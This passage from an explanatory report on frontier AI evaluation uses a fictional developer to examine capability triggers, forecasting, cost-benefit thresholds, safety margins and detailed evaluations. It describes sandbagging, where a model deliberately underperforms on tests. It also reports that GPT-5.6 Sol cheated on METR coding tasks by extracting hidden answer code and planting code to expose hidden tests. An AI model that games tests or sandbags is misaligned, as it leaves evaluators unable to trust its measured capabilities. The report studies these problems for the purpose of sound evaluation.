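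The best remedy is to test a version that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI does. If Larkfield has no such version on the night of the test, it can count each refusal as a correct answer. L5 then gets 213 out of 300, or 71 percent, and the trigger fires. This will sometimes be a false alarm, but a false alarm only requires a second run with a better version of the model.

Minor problems more easily distort the results of tests in which a model works through a long task with tools. A model may fail at hacking because its software cuts off long outputs, or because it gives up after a mistyped command. For these tests, METR's template asks developers to try several versions of the supporting software, train the model to use tools, and read the transcripts for simple failures. Reading twenty failed attempts takes an afternoon and will often show whether the model failed because of the task or the set-up.

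A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either find a method that overcomes it or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score. An automated test is poorly suited to detecting sandbagging because grading final answers doesn't show whether a mistake was deliberate.

Larkfield could measure the usual gap between scores on the quick test and a fully elicited version by running both on a few older models. If full elicitation adds about eight points, Larkfield can lower the trigger by eight. But newer models may gain more from good tools than older ones did, so Larkfield would need to check this allowance regularly.

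AI research is partly an exception to this problem. In biology or hacking, a determined attacker may well try harder than the testers, but Google DeepMind doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does itself. It therefore also uses its own rate of progress to judge how close a model is to automating that research.

### Forecasting the score

If Larkfield could predict L5's score before training finished, it could book the virologists in advance. In its template, METR asks developers to forecast how much training compute a model would need to pass each threshold, and to share the estimate with an outside auditor every three to six months.

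The usual method is to train smaller models in the same way and extend the trend. Percentages make this awkward because they flatten out near 0 and 100, so forecasters often convert each score *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can follow a straighter line. Suppose Larkfield has three smaller models:

| Training compute (operations) | Score | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²³ | 20% | −1.39 |
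| 10²⁴ | 35% | −0.62 |
| 10²⁵ | 52% | 0.08 |

The log-odds rise by about 0.73 for every tenfold increase in compute. Extending the line to L5's 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations gives log-odds of 0.50, or a score of 62 percent. The line reaches the trigger at 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so Larkfield would know before the run began that an alarm was likely. The forecast is four points below L5's actual score of 66 percent.

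Larkfield could also test L5 itself at intervals during training and extrapolate from those scores. This accounts for anything unusual about L5, but half-trained models tend to score too low.

The record of such forecasts is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successful prediction of GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It also mentions a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) first predicted how much probability its largest model would give to the right answers on a science test, then converted that into a score that was only slightly too low.

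In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on many tasks and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Developers tend to publicise the forecasts that worked, so this broader survey is probably a better guide to whether performance on a new test will scale predictably.

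Another approach uses scores from models that other companies have already released. In early 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, predicted that the best systems would solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, among the best results at the time. An error of about six points would matter little for booking specialists, but it is nearly half of Larkfield's 15-point margin.

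Forecasts are therefore reliable enough to schedule an evaluation, but not to replace it. METR's template uses them for more than scheduling. Before a developer trains its leading model further, it must argue, partly from such trends, that the next stage won't pass a dangerous threshold without the right safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument. If the forecast is too low, the developer finds out only after the model has passed the threshold. Testing at several points during the training run would limit how far the model could go past the threshold.

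### When every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. MMLU is close to this point in METR's table, where GPT-4o scores 85.7 percent and o1 scores 91.8 percent. With so few points left to gain, flaws in 5 percent of the questions can affect scores as much as a real difference between two models.

A trigger stops being useful once every new model scores above the set value, even if the top score is nowhere near 100, because it no longer helps select which ones to study more closely. Magic set its value at 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, and METR lists the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 48.8 percent on problems from spring 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported 65.9 percent for R1, which anyone could download. LiveCodeBench regularly adds new problems, so these scores aren't strictly comparable, but a value that looked demanding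 in 2024 would flag almost any serious model soon afterwards.

A benchmark that is far from saturated can still miss a gain in capability, and this fault is harder to notice than saturation. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, METR gives scores of 39.0 percent for GPT-4o and 42.6 percent for o1. Between the same two models, BioLP-Bench scores rose from 20 to 33 percent. A trigger based on SimpleQA would have barely registered the arrival of reasoning models. Before adopting a benchmark, a developer should check that scores rise clearly between two models that experts already agree are very different in capability.

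If every model passes the short test, the developer can evaluate every model in detail, which is the safest course if it releases two models a year and has the staff. A developer that releases an update every two weeks has to raise the passing score or find a harder test.

Raising the trigger score is reasonable if detailed evaluations have shown that models above the old value were harmless. Google DeepMind's framework allows the response plan to include moving an alert threshold if a model reaches it but proves to be far from the critical level and the risks remain acceptable. Raising the score is much less reasonable if the evaluations were inconclusive. Suppose L5's successors score 72 and 79, and the committee can't rule out danger in either. Raising the trigger to 80 would reduce alarms without any evidence that models scoring 79 are safe.

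A harder test is more likely to miss a dangerous model, because the model may be unable to do the task. For example, Larkfield might replace its written questions with photographs of failed experiments, which its current models read poorly. The new test would then miss a model that was bad at reading photographs but excellent at following a novice's typed description. Larkfield could keep running the written test as well, and order a detailed evaluation of any model that does unusually well on either.

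## Deciding how early the trigger should fire

If Larkfield lowered its trigger from 60 to 50, it would put more harmless models through weeks of testing. If it raised the trigger to 70, it would release more dangerous models without examining them. To choose a setting, Larkfield needs to know how often each stage is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is. It must also allow for the progress its researchers will make while the evaluators are working.

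### What two stages miss

In this invented example, 5 of every 100 models are over the capability threshold. The trigger flags 95 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. The detailed evaluation correctly identifies 90 percent of the over-threshold models it examines and clears all the others.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Models the trigger flags | 4.75 | 19 | 23.75 |
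| Models the detailed evaluation finds dangerous | 4.275 | 0 | 4.275 |

The evaluators examine about 24 models instead of 100. Only one in five flagged models is over the threshold, so even when the trigger works as intended, the evaluators will clear all of the models in any given run of four about 45 percent of the time. Four cleared models in a row are therefore a poor reason to raise the trigger.

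Together, the two stages detect 85.5 percent of dangerous models (0.95 × 0.90) if their errors are independent, so that dangerous models the trigger misses are no harder for evaluators to recognise than any others. Evaluating all 100 models in detail would detect 90 percent. The trigger saves 76 detailed evaluations per 100 models, but the developer misses about one more dangerous model for every 440 it screens.

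A lower trigger might flag 99 percent of dangerous models and 50 percent of harmless ones. Together, the two stages would then detect 89.1 percent of the dangerous models, but the evaluators would have to examine 52 models. Lowering the trigger further could gain less than one percentage point, because the detailed evaluation misses a tenth of the dangerous models it examines. At that point, the developer should spend its money improving the evaluation.

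### When both stages miss the same models

The two stages often share a weakness. For example, a model that refuses dangerous questions may do badly both on a quick test and with the virologists. In the extreme case, the evaluators would have missed every dangerous model that the trigger misses, so the trigger adds no misses and joint detection rises from 85.5 to 90 percent.

Shared errors make the trigger look better, but they also make a second trigger less useful. If the errors were independent, a second trigger of the same quality would flag 95 percent of the dangerous models the first one missed, raising joint detection from 85.5 to 89.8 percent. However, the evaluators would have to examine about 39 models instead of 24. With shared errors, the second trigger either misses the same models or sends them to evaluators who clear them. Larkfield would gain more by adding a different kind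 of evidence to the detailed evaluation.

Larkfield also can't easily check whether its trigger detects 95 percent of dangerous models. A trigger that detected only 90 percent would flag ten dangerous models in a row about a third of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is at least 95 percent, Larkfield would have to see the trigger flag 59 dangerous models without a miss. No developer is likely to have 59 models that experts agree are dangerous, so any error rate Larkfield uses will be partly a guess.

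### When an evaluation is worth its cost

A developer can still compare the cost of an evaluation with the harm it might prevent. The comparison uses four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the model is over the threshold
- *C*, the cost of a detailed evaluation
- *L*, the average loss if the developer releases a dangerous model without noticing the danger
- *s*, the share of dangerous models that the evaluation detects

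Without an evaluation, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the developer pays *C* and still faces the chance that the evaluators miss the danger, so the expected cost is *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. The evaluation is worthwhile when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

p > C ÷ (L × s)

The rule assumes that once the developer finds the danger, its safeguards prevent the loss. Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million, and one in 1,000 unnoticed dangerous models leads to a catastrophe costing $400 billion. A miss then costs $400 million on average, or 200 times as much as the evaluation. With *C* = 1, *L* = 200 and *s* = 0.9, the developer should evaluate any model with more than a 0.56 percent chance of being over the threshold.

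In the example with 100 models, a flagged model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, far above the 0.56 percent threshold. The 76 unflagged models include 0.25 dangerous ones on average, so each has a 0.33 percent chance of being dangerous. That is below the threshold, so the developer can skip their detailed evaluations.

But small changes in these assumptions would reverse the result. If the trigger flagged only 90 percent of dangerous models, each unflagged model would have a 0.65 percent chance of being dangerous, and the developer should evaluate all of them. The same would be true if dangerous models were more common, at about 8 in every 100. The share may well be higher than that at a company whose models are all near the threshold. This supports Google DeepMind's practice of fully assessing every new frontier model before its first general release, whatever the quick tests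 show.

The decision about unflagged models is harder if the evaluation tends to miss the same dangerous models as the trigger. If the evaluators would detect only 30 percent of the dangerous models that the trigger misses, *s* is 0.3 for this group, and the evaluation is worthwhile only if an unflagged model has more than a 1.7 percent probability of being dangerous. Because the rule sets a higher threshold for less reliable evaluations, a developer could use it to excuse skipping a bad evaluation that the developer ought to improve.

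### Turning the rule into a score

Larkfield thinks a dangerous model would score about 75 on its 300 questions, but it isn't sure. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, there is a 0.56 percent chance that the true danger level is at or below about 60. The cost rule therefore puts the trigger at 60, where Larkfield has it. Changing one input at a time moves it as follows:

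| Change | Evaluate above this probability | Trigger score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.56% | 60 |
| A miss costs ten times as much | 0.056% | 55 |
| An evaluation costs ten times as much | 5.6% | 65 |
| The evaluation detects only half of dangerous models | 1.0% | 61 |
| The standard deviation is 10 points instead of 6 | 0.56% | 50 |

A tenfold change in either cost moves the trigger by about 5 points, while greater uncertainty about the danger level moves it by 10. Larkfield would therefore gain more from checking its test against how real people and models perform than from arguing at length about the cost of a catastrophe.

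The cost of delay can still change the decision. If a five-week wait loses Larkfield $70 million in sales, the evaluation costs $72 million in total and is worthwhile only if the model has at least a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. In the earlier example, even the flagged models would then barely justify an evaluation. Larkfield bears the cost of the delay, while most of the harm from a missed dangerous model would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses would set the trigger too high, so outsiders have good reason to review the figures it uses.

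### Allowing for progress during the process

Larkfield's researchers keep working while the virologists test L5, so the company may have a much better model by the time new safeguards are ready. The cost rule doesn't account for this because it treats L5 as a finished product. The trigger must fire early enough for Larkfield to finish the whole process before any of its models reaches the capability threshold.

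Suppose Larkfield runs its quick test every 8 weeks. It allows 6 weeks for the detailed evaluation and the committee's decision, then 10 weeks to prepare safeguards. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger in one test, and Larkfield doesn't find out that its models have passed the trigger until the next test, 8 weeks later. It then needs another 16 weeks to evaluate and prepare, for a total of 24 weeks.

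If ability doubles every four months, or about 17.3 weeks, it grows 2.6-fold in that time:

2^(24 ÷ 17.3) = 2.6

The trigger must therefore sit at 1 ÷ 2.6, or about 38 percent, of the capability threshold. If the quick test might also understate a model's ability by a factor of 1.5, the trigger must be lower by the same factor, at about 26 percent. The general formula is:

trigger ÷ threshold = 1 ÷ (m × 2^(t ÷ d))

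Here *t* is the total time, *d* is the doubling time in the same units, and *m* is the possible measurement error.

The percentages make sense only if the measure of ability has a true zero, so that twice the number means twice the ability. Task length is one such measure. If Larkfield's cyber threshold is the ability to complete hacking jobs that take an expert 40 hours, the trigger should fire at about 15 hours, or about 10 hours after allowing for measurement error.

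The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Total weeks | Trigger, as a share of the threshold | With a 1.5-fold measurement error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24 | 38% | 26% |
| Test every week | 17 | 51% | 34% |
| Test every 26 weeks | 42 | 19% | 12% |
| Finish the evaluation in 3 weeks | 21 | 43% | 29% |
| Start preparing safeguards when the trigger fires | 18 | 49% | 32% |
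| Have the safeguards ready beforehand | 14 | 57% | 38% |
| Ability doubles every 89 days | 24 | 27% | 18% |
| Ability doubles every two months | 24 | 15% | 10% |

Having safeguards ready helps more than any other change Larkfield can make, because it removes the longest step. Google DeepMind (2025) says it already applies safety and security measures before its models reach specific critical levels. Halving the evaluation time helps much less and could make the evaluation worse.

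Progress at twice the assumed speed has a larger effect than any of Larkfield's own choices, and estimates of the current speed differ. METR measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but a correction in March lowered some recent scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires 80 percent success. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the pace of the newest models is especially uncertain. A cautious developer would assume a doubling time of 89 days or less.

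### Converting a margin from points to weeks

Larkfield can estimate how long its models will take to go from 60 to 75 points, but it can't put its biology trigger at 38 percent of 75 points, because a percentage score has no fixed relationship to ability.

L5 had five times the effective compute of its predecessor and scored 66, up from 48. On the log-odds scale, which Larkfield also uses for forecasting, this is a rise of 0.74. Going from 60 to 75 is a rise of 0.69, which at the same rate would take about 4.5 times the effective compute.

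Anthropic's example of ordinary progress was a ninefold increase in effective compute each year. At that pace, Larkfield has about 36 weeks between 60 and 75, more than the 24 it needs. If effective compute grows 81-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example of doubled progress, Larkfield has only 18 weeks. A 15-point margin can therefore become too small if progress speeds up.

### Where growth isn't smooth

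The calculation assumes that ability rises steadily, but a company's best model improves in steps. Anthropic noted in its 2023 policy that developers train models in discrete sizes and that evaluating one partway through training takes extra effort. Suppose Larkfield's best model is just below the trigger and the next is four times as able. If Larkfield tests only finished models, it has to allow for the fourfold jump as well as the growth during the 16 weeks of evaluation and preparation. It would then need to set the trigger at about 13 percent of the threshold, even with no measurement error. Testing during training would reduce the jump between tests and let Larkfield set the trigger higher.

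A dangerous ability can also appear more suddenly than the proxy suggests. A modest gain in accuracy per step can make the 20-step task feasible, but a trigger that measured single steps would show only a slow rise. Larkfield could reduce this problem by measuring how many consecutive steps a model can complete.

The doubling time can also change partway through the process. If it falls from four months to two after the first 8 weeks, ability grows nearly fivefold in 24 weeks instead of 2.6-fold. Past data will show the change late. In 2024, Anthropic adopted a threshold that included a roughly thousandfold increase in effective compute over a year. The commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that by the time a developer had observed such an increase over the previous year, progress would already be faster than that. Larkfield should therefore calculate its margin from the fastest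 pace it thinks plausible over the next six months, and recalculate it whenever new results suggest that the pace has changed.

### Anthropic's sixfold margin

Anthropic tried to build a numerical margin into its 2023 policy. Its tests were supposed to fire when a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of concern. Because the company tested after every fourfold increase, a model just below the warning level at one test would still be a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern at the next. Anthropic intended this remaining margin to let training continue safely during the evaluation.

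How long a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute takes depends on the pace of progress. In its 2024 policy, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown roughly 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It multiplied yearly growth factors of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training, and called the last figure informal. At that rate, a 1.5-fold increase takes about six weeks, which is enough time for an evaluation but leaves none for building safeguards.

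Anthropic didn't need to include time for preparing safeguards in its margin because it had promised to pause training if they weren't ready. It no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do. A developer that intends to keep training must include that time, so it needs a wider margin than one that will pause.

The 2023 policy also said what Anthropic would do if the margin turned out to be wrong. If an investigation found that the test had fired more than a factor of six too early and the model posed no serious risk, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need a larger margin or a test after every twofold increase. With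 a sixfold margin, testing that often would leave a factor of three for the evaluation instead of 1.5.

To use these rules, Anthropic had to know how far its tests were from the danger level, but it had no reliable way to find out. In its plan for testing autonomy, for example, the company gave the model tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. The warning fired if the model passed half the tasks. This is cautious in one respect, since a model that succeeds on only 7 percent of tries has about an even chance of passing a task. But nothing in the design connects passing half the tasks with a sixfold gap in effective compute.

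The example test also had only five tasks. A model that could get credit for 60 percent of all similar tasks would still have nearly a one-in-three chance of getting two or fewer out of five, too few to trigger the warning. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* made a similar point. Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and planned to improve them.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy, and it posted the review on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Its techniques couldn't predict a margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Those methods were good enough under such conditions, when a precise margin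 matters least, but Anthropic said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

Anthropic dropped the number from the new policy, explaining in its changelog that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to say precisely how much distance to require. Instead, evaluators had to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available ways of improving it after training. In the 2024 text, Anthropic also asked them to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would raise the test results before the next full round. They had to leave some room in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the following months, though the company called such effects very difficult to estimate.

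Anthropic also used an easier ability as an early marker. It considered its threshold for automated AI research ruled out if tests showed that a model couldn't independently do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. If a model could do them, Anthropic would test for the full threshold, and it aimed to have stronger security in place or nearly in place by then. This margin is easier to test than a sixfold gap in effective compute, because evaluators can watch a model attempt the tasks. But they can't tell from the results how many months separate the marker from the threshold.

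Google DeepMind's 2024 framework promised an "adequate safety buffer" to cover the gap between evaluations under its sixfold and three-month rules, but the company never gave that buffer a number. The commentary *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* explains that the early warnings are meant to make those gaps acceptable. If only the sixfold rule prompted tests, the warning would have to fire a factor of six below the critical level just to cover the gap. A six-week evaluation would raise that factor to nine at Anthropic's estimated rate of progress. The three-month rule would often bring the test forward, so the margin could be smaller in practice.

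### Testing less often to test better

Anthropic's review also found that the company had missed the three-month deadline for its latest evaluations by three days. Anthropic says its teams used the time to improve elicitation, which made the results better. If the deadline counted only the finishing date, the company could have complied by running a worse test.

The delay also exposed an ambiguity about whether an evaluation had to start or finish within the interval. A developer can't be sure in advance how long a thorough evaluation will take. The 2024 policy specified when an evaluation should begin and extended the interval to six months. According to Anthropic, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

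At 35-fold growth a year, effective compute rises about 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six. Six months of growth would therefore have used up almost all of the old sixfold margin. Adding the month that Anthropic hoped each evaluation would take brings the increase to about eightfold. The separate compute trigger might not have fired first, because it measured only pretrained models. Without the post-training gains, Anthropic's estimate is about 12-fold growth a year, at which a fourfold increase takes nearly seven months.

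Better tests can make up for some of this. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 during the extra three months. The longer interval is safer only if the extra preparation reduces the possible measurement error by more than that factor, for example from threefold to 1.5-fold. METR found a slower pace for the whole period since 2019, with ability doubling about every 196 days. At that pace, the error must shrink by a factor of more than 1.4. With a two-month doubling time, it must shrink by a factor of more than 2.8, and few improvements in testing are likely to achieve that.

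Anthropic found that some of its 2024 evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or make several attempts, but it still judged the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disputes this, quoting an earlier Anthropic report on Claude 3 that expected better methods to increase the model's abilities considerably. An Anthropic employee replied that the tests had fallen well short, but that this didn't matter because the model was far enough from the thresholds. A weak test can be acceptable when a model is that far away, but each new generation of models comes closer to the thresholds.

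The critic accepts six months as reasonable for the models of 2024, but objects to relying on an evaluation several months old once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster. A company could then release a much more capable model because an old result had seemed to leave enough margin. Testing the final model before release would prevent this, but the critic concedes that it would also delay the release and give the company a reason to rush the evaluation. Anthropic adopted its longer interval to relieve the same pressure to rush.

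The critic also pointed out that Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown enough, without saying how often. If it checked every two months, it might find that no assessment was due at five and a half months and not check again until seven and a half. An Anthropic employee read the policy as already requiring a full assessment at least every six months. The critic agreed that this was surely the intention but wanted the company to say so explicitly.

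Anthropic's reason for testing less often applies to the detailed evaluation, which needs specialists and careful preparation, but not to a quick automated test. Larkfield can run its 300 questions in one night, so it could run them every week and raise its trigger from 38 to 51 percent of the threshold without rushing the virologists. For this to work, the framework has to state separate intervals for the quick test and the detailed evaluation, and let a high score on the quick test start a detailed evaluation before the next one is due.

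## Running the detailed evaluation and checking the trigger against it

A weekly quick test can start a detailed evaluation in good time, but it can't predict the result. That result determines which safeguards L5 gets. Larkfield also has nothing else to check its trigger against, because nobody knows whether 60 percent was a sensible score until evaluators have examined some models thoroughly.

### From elicitation to determination

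Evaluators begin with elicitation, because weak elicitation makes every later result unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), recommends working with the team that did the model's post-training and sorting failures by cause, since an attacker could quickly fix a clumsy prompt or a broken tool but not a real gap in the model's ability. OpenAI matches the elicitation effort to the access attackers will have, so if it plans to release a model's weights, its evaluators should also try fine-tuning.

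The choice of supporting software can greatly change a result. In one test of AI research skill, Claude Opus 4.6 had to make code run faster, and Anthropic's threshold was a 100-fold speedup. The commentary *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* points out that one experimental set-up produced a 427-fold speedup, more than the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic associates with about 40 hours of expert work.

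Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes tests on several snapshots from different points in training, some of them without safety training. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in hacking or autonomy, so Anthropic used the best score any of them achieved. This may overstate what the released model can do, but that is safer than understating it.

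Next, specialists test the steps that stop most attackers, which the Forum calls bottlenecks. If a novice using the model still performs far below an expert on a step that every attacker must complete, the bottleneck probably remains. But the specialists may have picked the wrong step. The Forum gives the example of a model that is bad at thinking up new biological threats but could still help someone in other ways.

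Evaluators who simulate a long stretch of an attack don't have to guess which step matters. In cybersecurity, for example, they can ask the model to find an unknown flaw in a closed test environment and build a complete attack on it without guidance. In biology, they have to use harmless substitutes. A simulation can also make the task too easy, because the evaluators provide the goal, the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

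The Forum calls controlled trials with people, like Larkfield's, extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically on a representative model, not before every release.

Outside reviewers then examine the evidence or collect their own, and the terms of their access affect how much the public can rely on their findings. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited written reasoning. In return, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

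The last step is the determination. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's biology, cyber and AI research teams wrote a report, and a separate internal team criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the determination. The Forum favours separating evaluators from decision-makers in this way so that evaluators face less pressure from the project.

These stages take very different amounts of time. According to the Forum, developers can compare a model with its predecessors on automated benchmarks within days, and expert testing of bottlenecks takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings need follow-up. METR took just over seven weeks to review one section of an Anthropic risk report. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial,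 which ran for eight weeks. The results came out six months after it ended. Its 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. If Larkfield paid volunteers $25 an hour, a trial of that size would cost about $570,000 in wages. Larkfield's five-week evaluation leaves time for a short trial of one exercise, but not for a trial on this scale.

### What each finding requires

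Before evaluators accept a success as proof that a model has reached a threshold, they must check that the model hadn't seen the answer in training, that no person supplied the hard part, and that the model can repeat the success. To rule a threshold out, they must show either that the model lacks something an attacker needs, or that the model's effect would be too small even on the highest plausible estimate.

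In a trial, evaluators can therefore look at opposite ends of the same range. Under Larkfield's rule, a model that at least doubles the number of volunteers who finish the exercise is over the threshold. A trial gives a range of plausible ratios:

| Plausible range | Finding under the doubling rule |
| --- | --- |
| 2.3 to 4.1 | The model has reached the threshold |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | The trial rules out a doubling |
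| 0.7 to 2.6 | The trial settles nothing |

A researcher would call the last two results "not statistically significant" because both ranges include 1, the value for no effect. But only the 0.8-to-1.6 result is reassuring. A company is therefore wrong to report a lack of significance as evidence of safety, and it can easily get such a result by running a small trial.

Because prompts and tools keep improving, the Forum suggests treating a negative result as valid only for a limited time. It also warns that attackers can combine models. One that is good at ideas and one that is good at details could each fail a test that the pair would pass.

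### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, shows how far a proxy and a trial can diverge. Virologists developed and reviewed its 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Experts scored only 21.1 percent on the 107 questions that don't need an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Leading models had outscored expert virologists on the test by 2025. The Beam report cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

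Hong and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps beginners. The participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on this virology test and used them without safety classifiers. Each participant worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

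| Outcome | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The group with models did worse by one person on the main outcome. It did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

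Because so few people finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the pooled results of all five tasks. They estimated that people with AI help succeed about 1.4 times as often on a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95 percent chance that the true ratio is in that range. If 20 percent of novices would succeed at a task unaided, the estimate for those with AI is 28 percent, but anything from 15 to 52 percent is plausible.

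This doesn't establish that the models were dangerous. The interval includes 1, the researchers devised the pooled analysis after the trial, and the outcome they had chosen in advance showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

The result doesn't rule out danger either. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks. With only 6.6 percent finishing, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12 percent. By a standard approximation, an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise would take about 640 people, four times as many as took part. The upper limit of 2.62 also exceeds the doubling in Larkfield's rule, although it makes much larger effects unlikely for these models and users.

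Even a precise ratio can't be compared with the risk limit without knowing a novice's baseline chance of success. With ten serious attempts a year, Larkfield's limit let its model add at most one in 10,000 to each attempt's chance of success. If a novice starts with a one-in-1,000 chance, a 1.4-fold increase adds about four times that limit. If the starting chance is one in 100,000, even a 2.62-fold increase adds about a sixth of the limit.

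The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. It ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, errors that better models or specialised biology tools could remove. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. Users may also get better at working with models, since 40 percent of those with AI access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

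A developer that had used expert-level performance on the virology test as its trigger would have started evaluating the leading models in 2025. The trial shows that a model can beat virologists on a written test without helping most beginners finish the work, so a high score shouldn't replace the evaluation. But it doesn't show that the trigger would have been a false alarm. Somebody would have to run a trial with models that score badly on the test to learn whether it misses dangerous ones.

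### When the scoring rule changes the answer

Software tasks are easier to measure than laboratory work because a computer can grade them and nobody has to recruit volunteers. Detailed measurements of software skill can still be unstable, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that METR's measure of task length, the 50 percent time horizon, doesn't measure how long the model itself keeps running.

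METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
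| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by METR's usual rule. If cheating counts as success, it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. The second estimate is about 24 times the first, a difference of 13 to 19 months of progress at the doubling times that METR and the UK AI Security Institute estimated earlier in 2026. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating didn't help, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

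METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring what a model achieves within the rules. It is less cautious for ruling out a capability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task without it. For example, Anthropic's corrections to its Opus 4.6 results describe 11 problems on a web-search test that the model had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. The overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent, because cheating had affected so few problems. Closing the loophole and repeating the task takes longer than choosing a scoring rule, but it tests directly whether the model can do the task without the shortcut.

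METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion was reasonable given the evidence METR had. But because quick proxies helped decide the result of the detailed evaluation, the result can't serve as an independent check on those proxies.

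### Ruling out a threshold by survey

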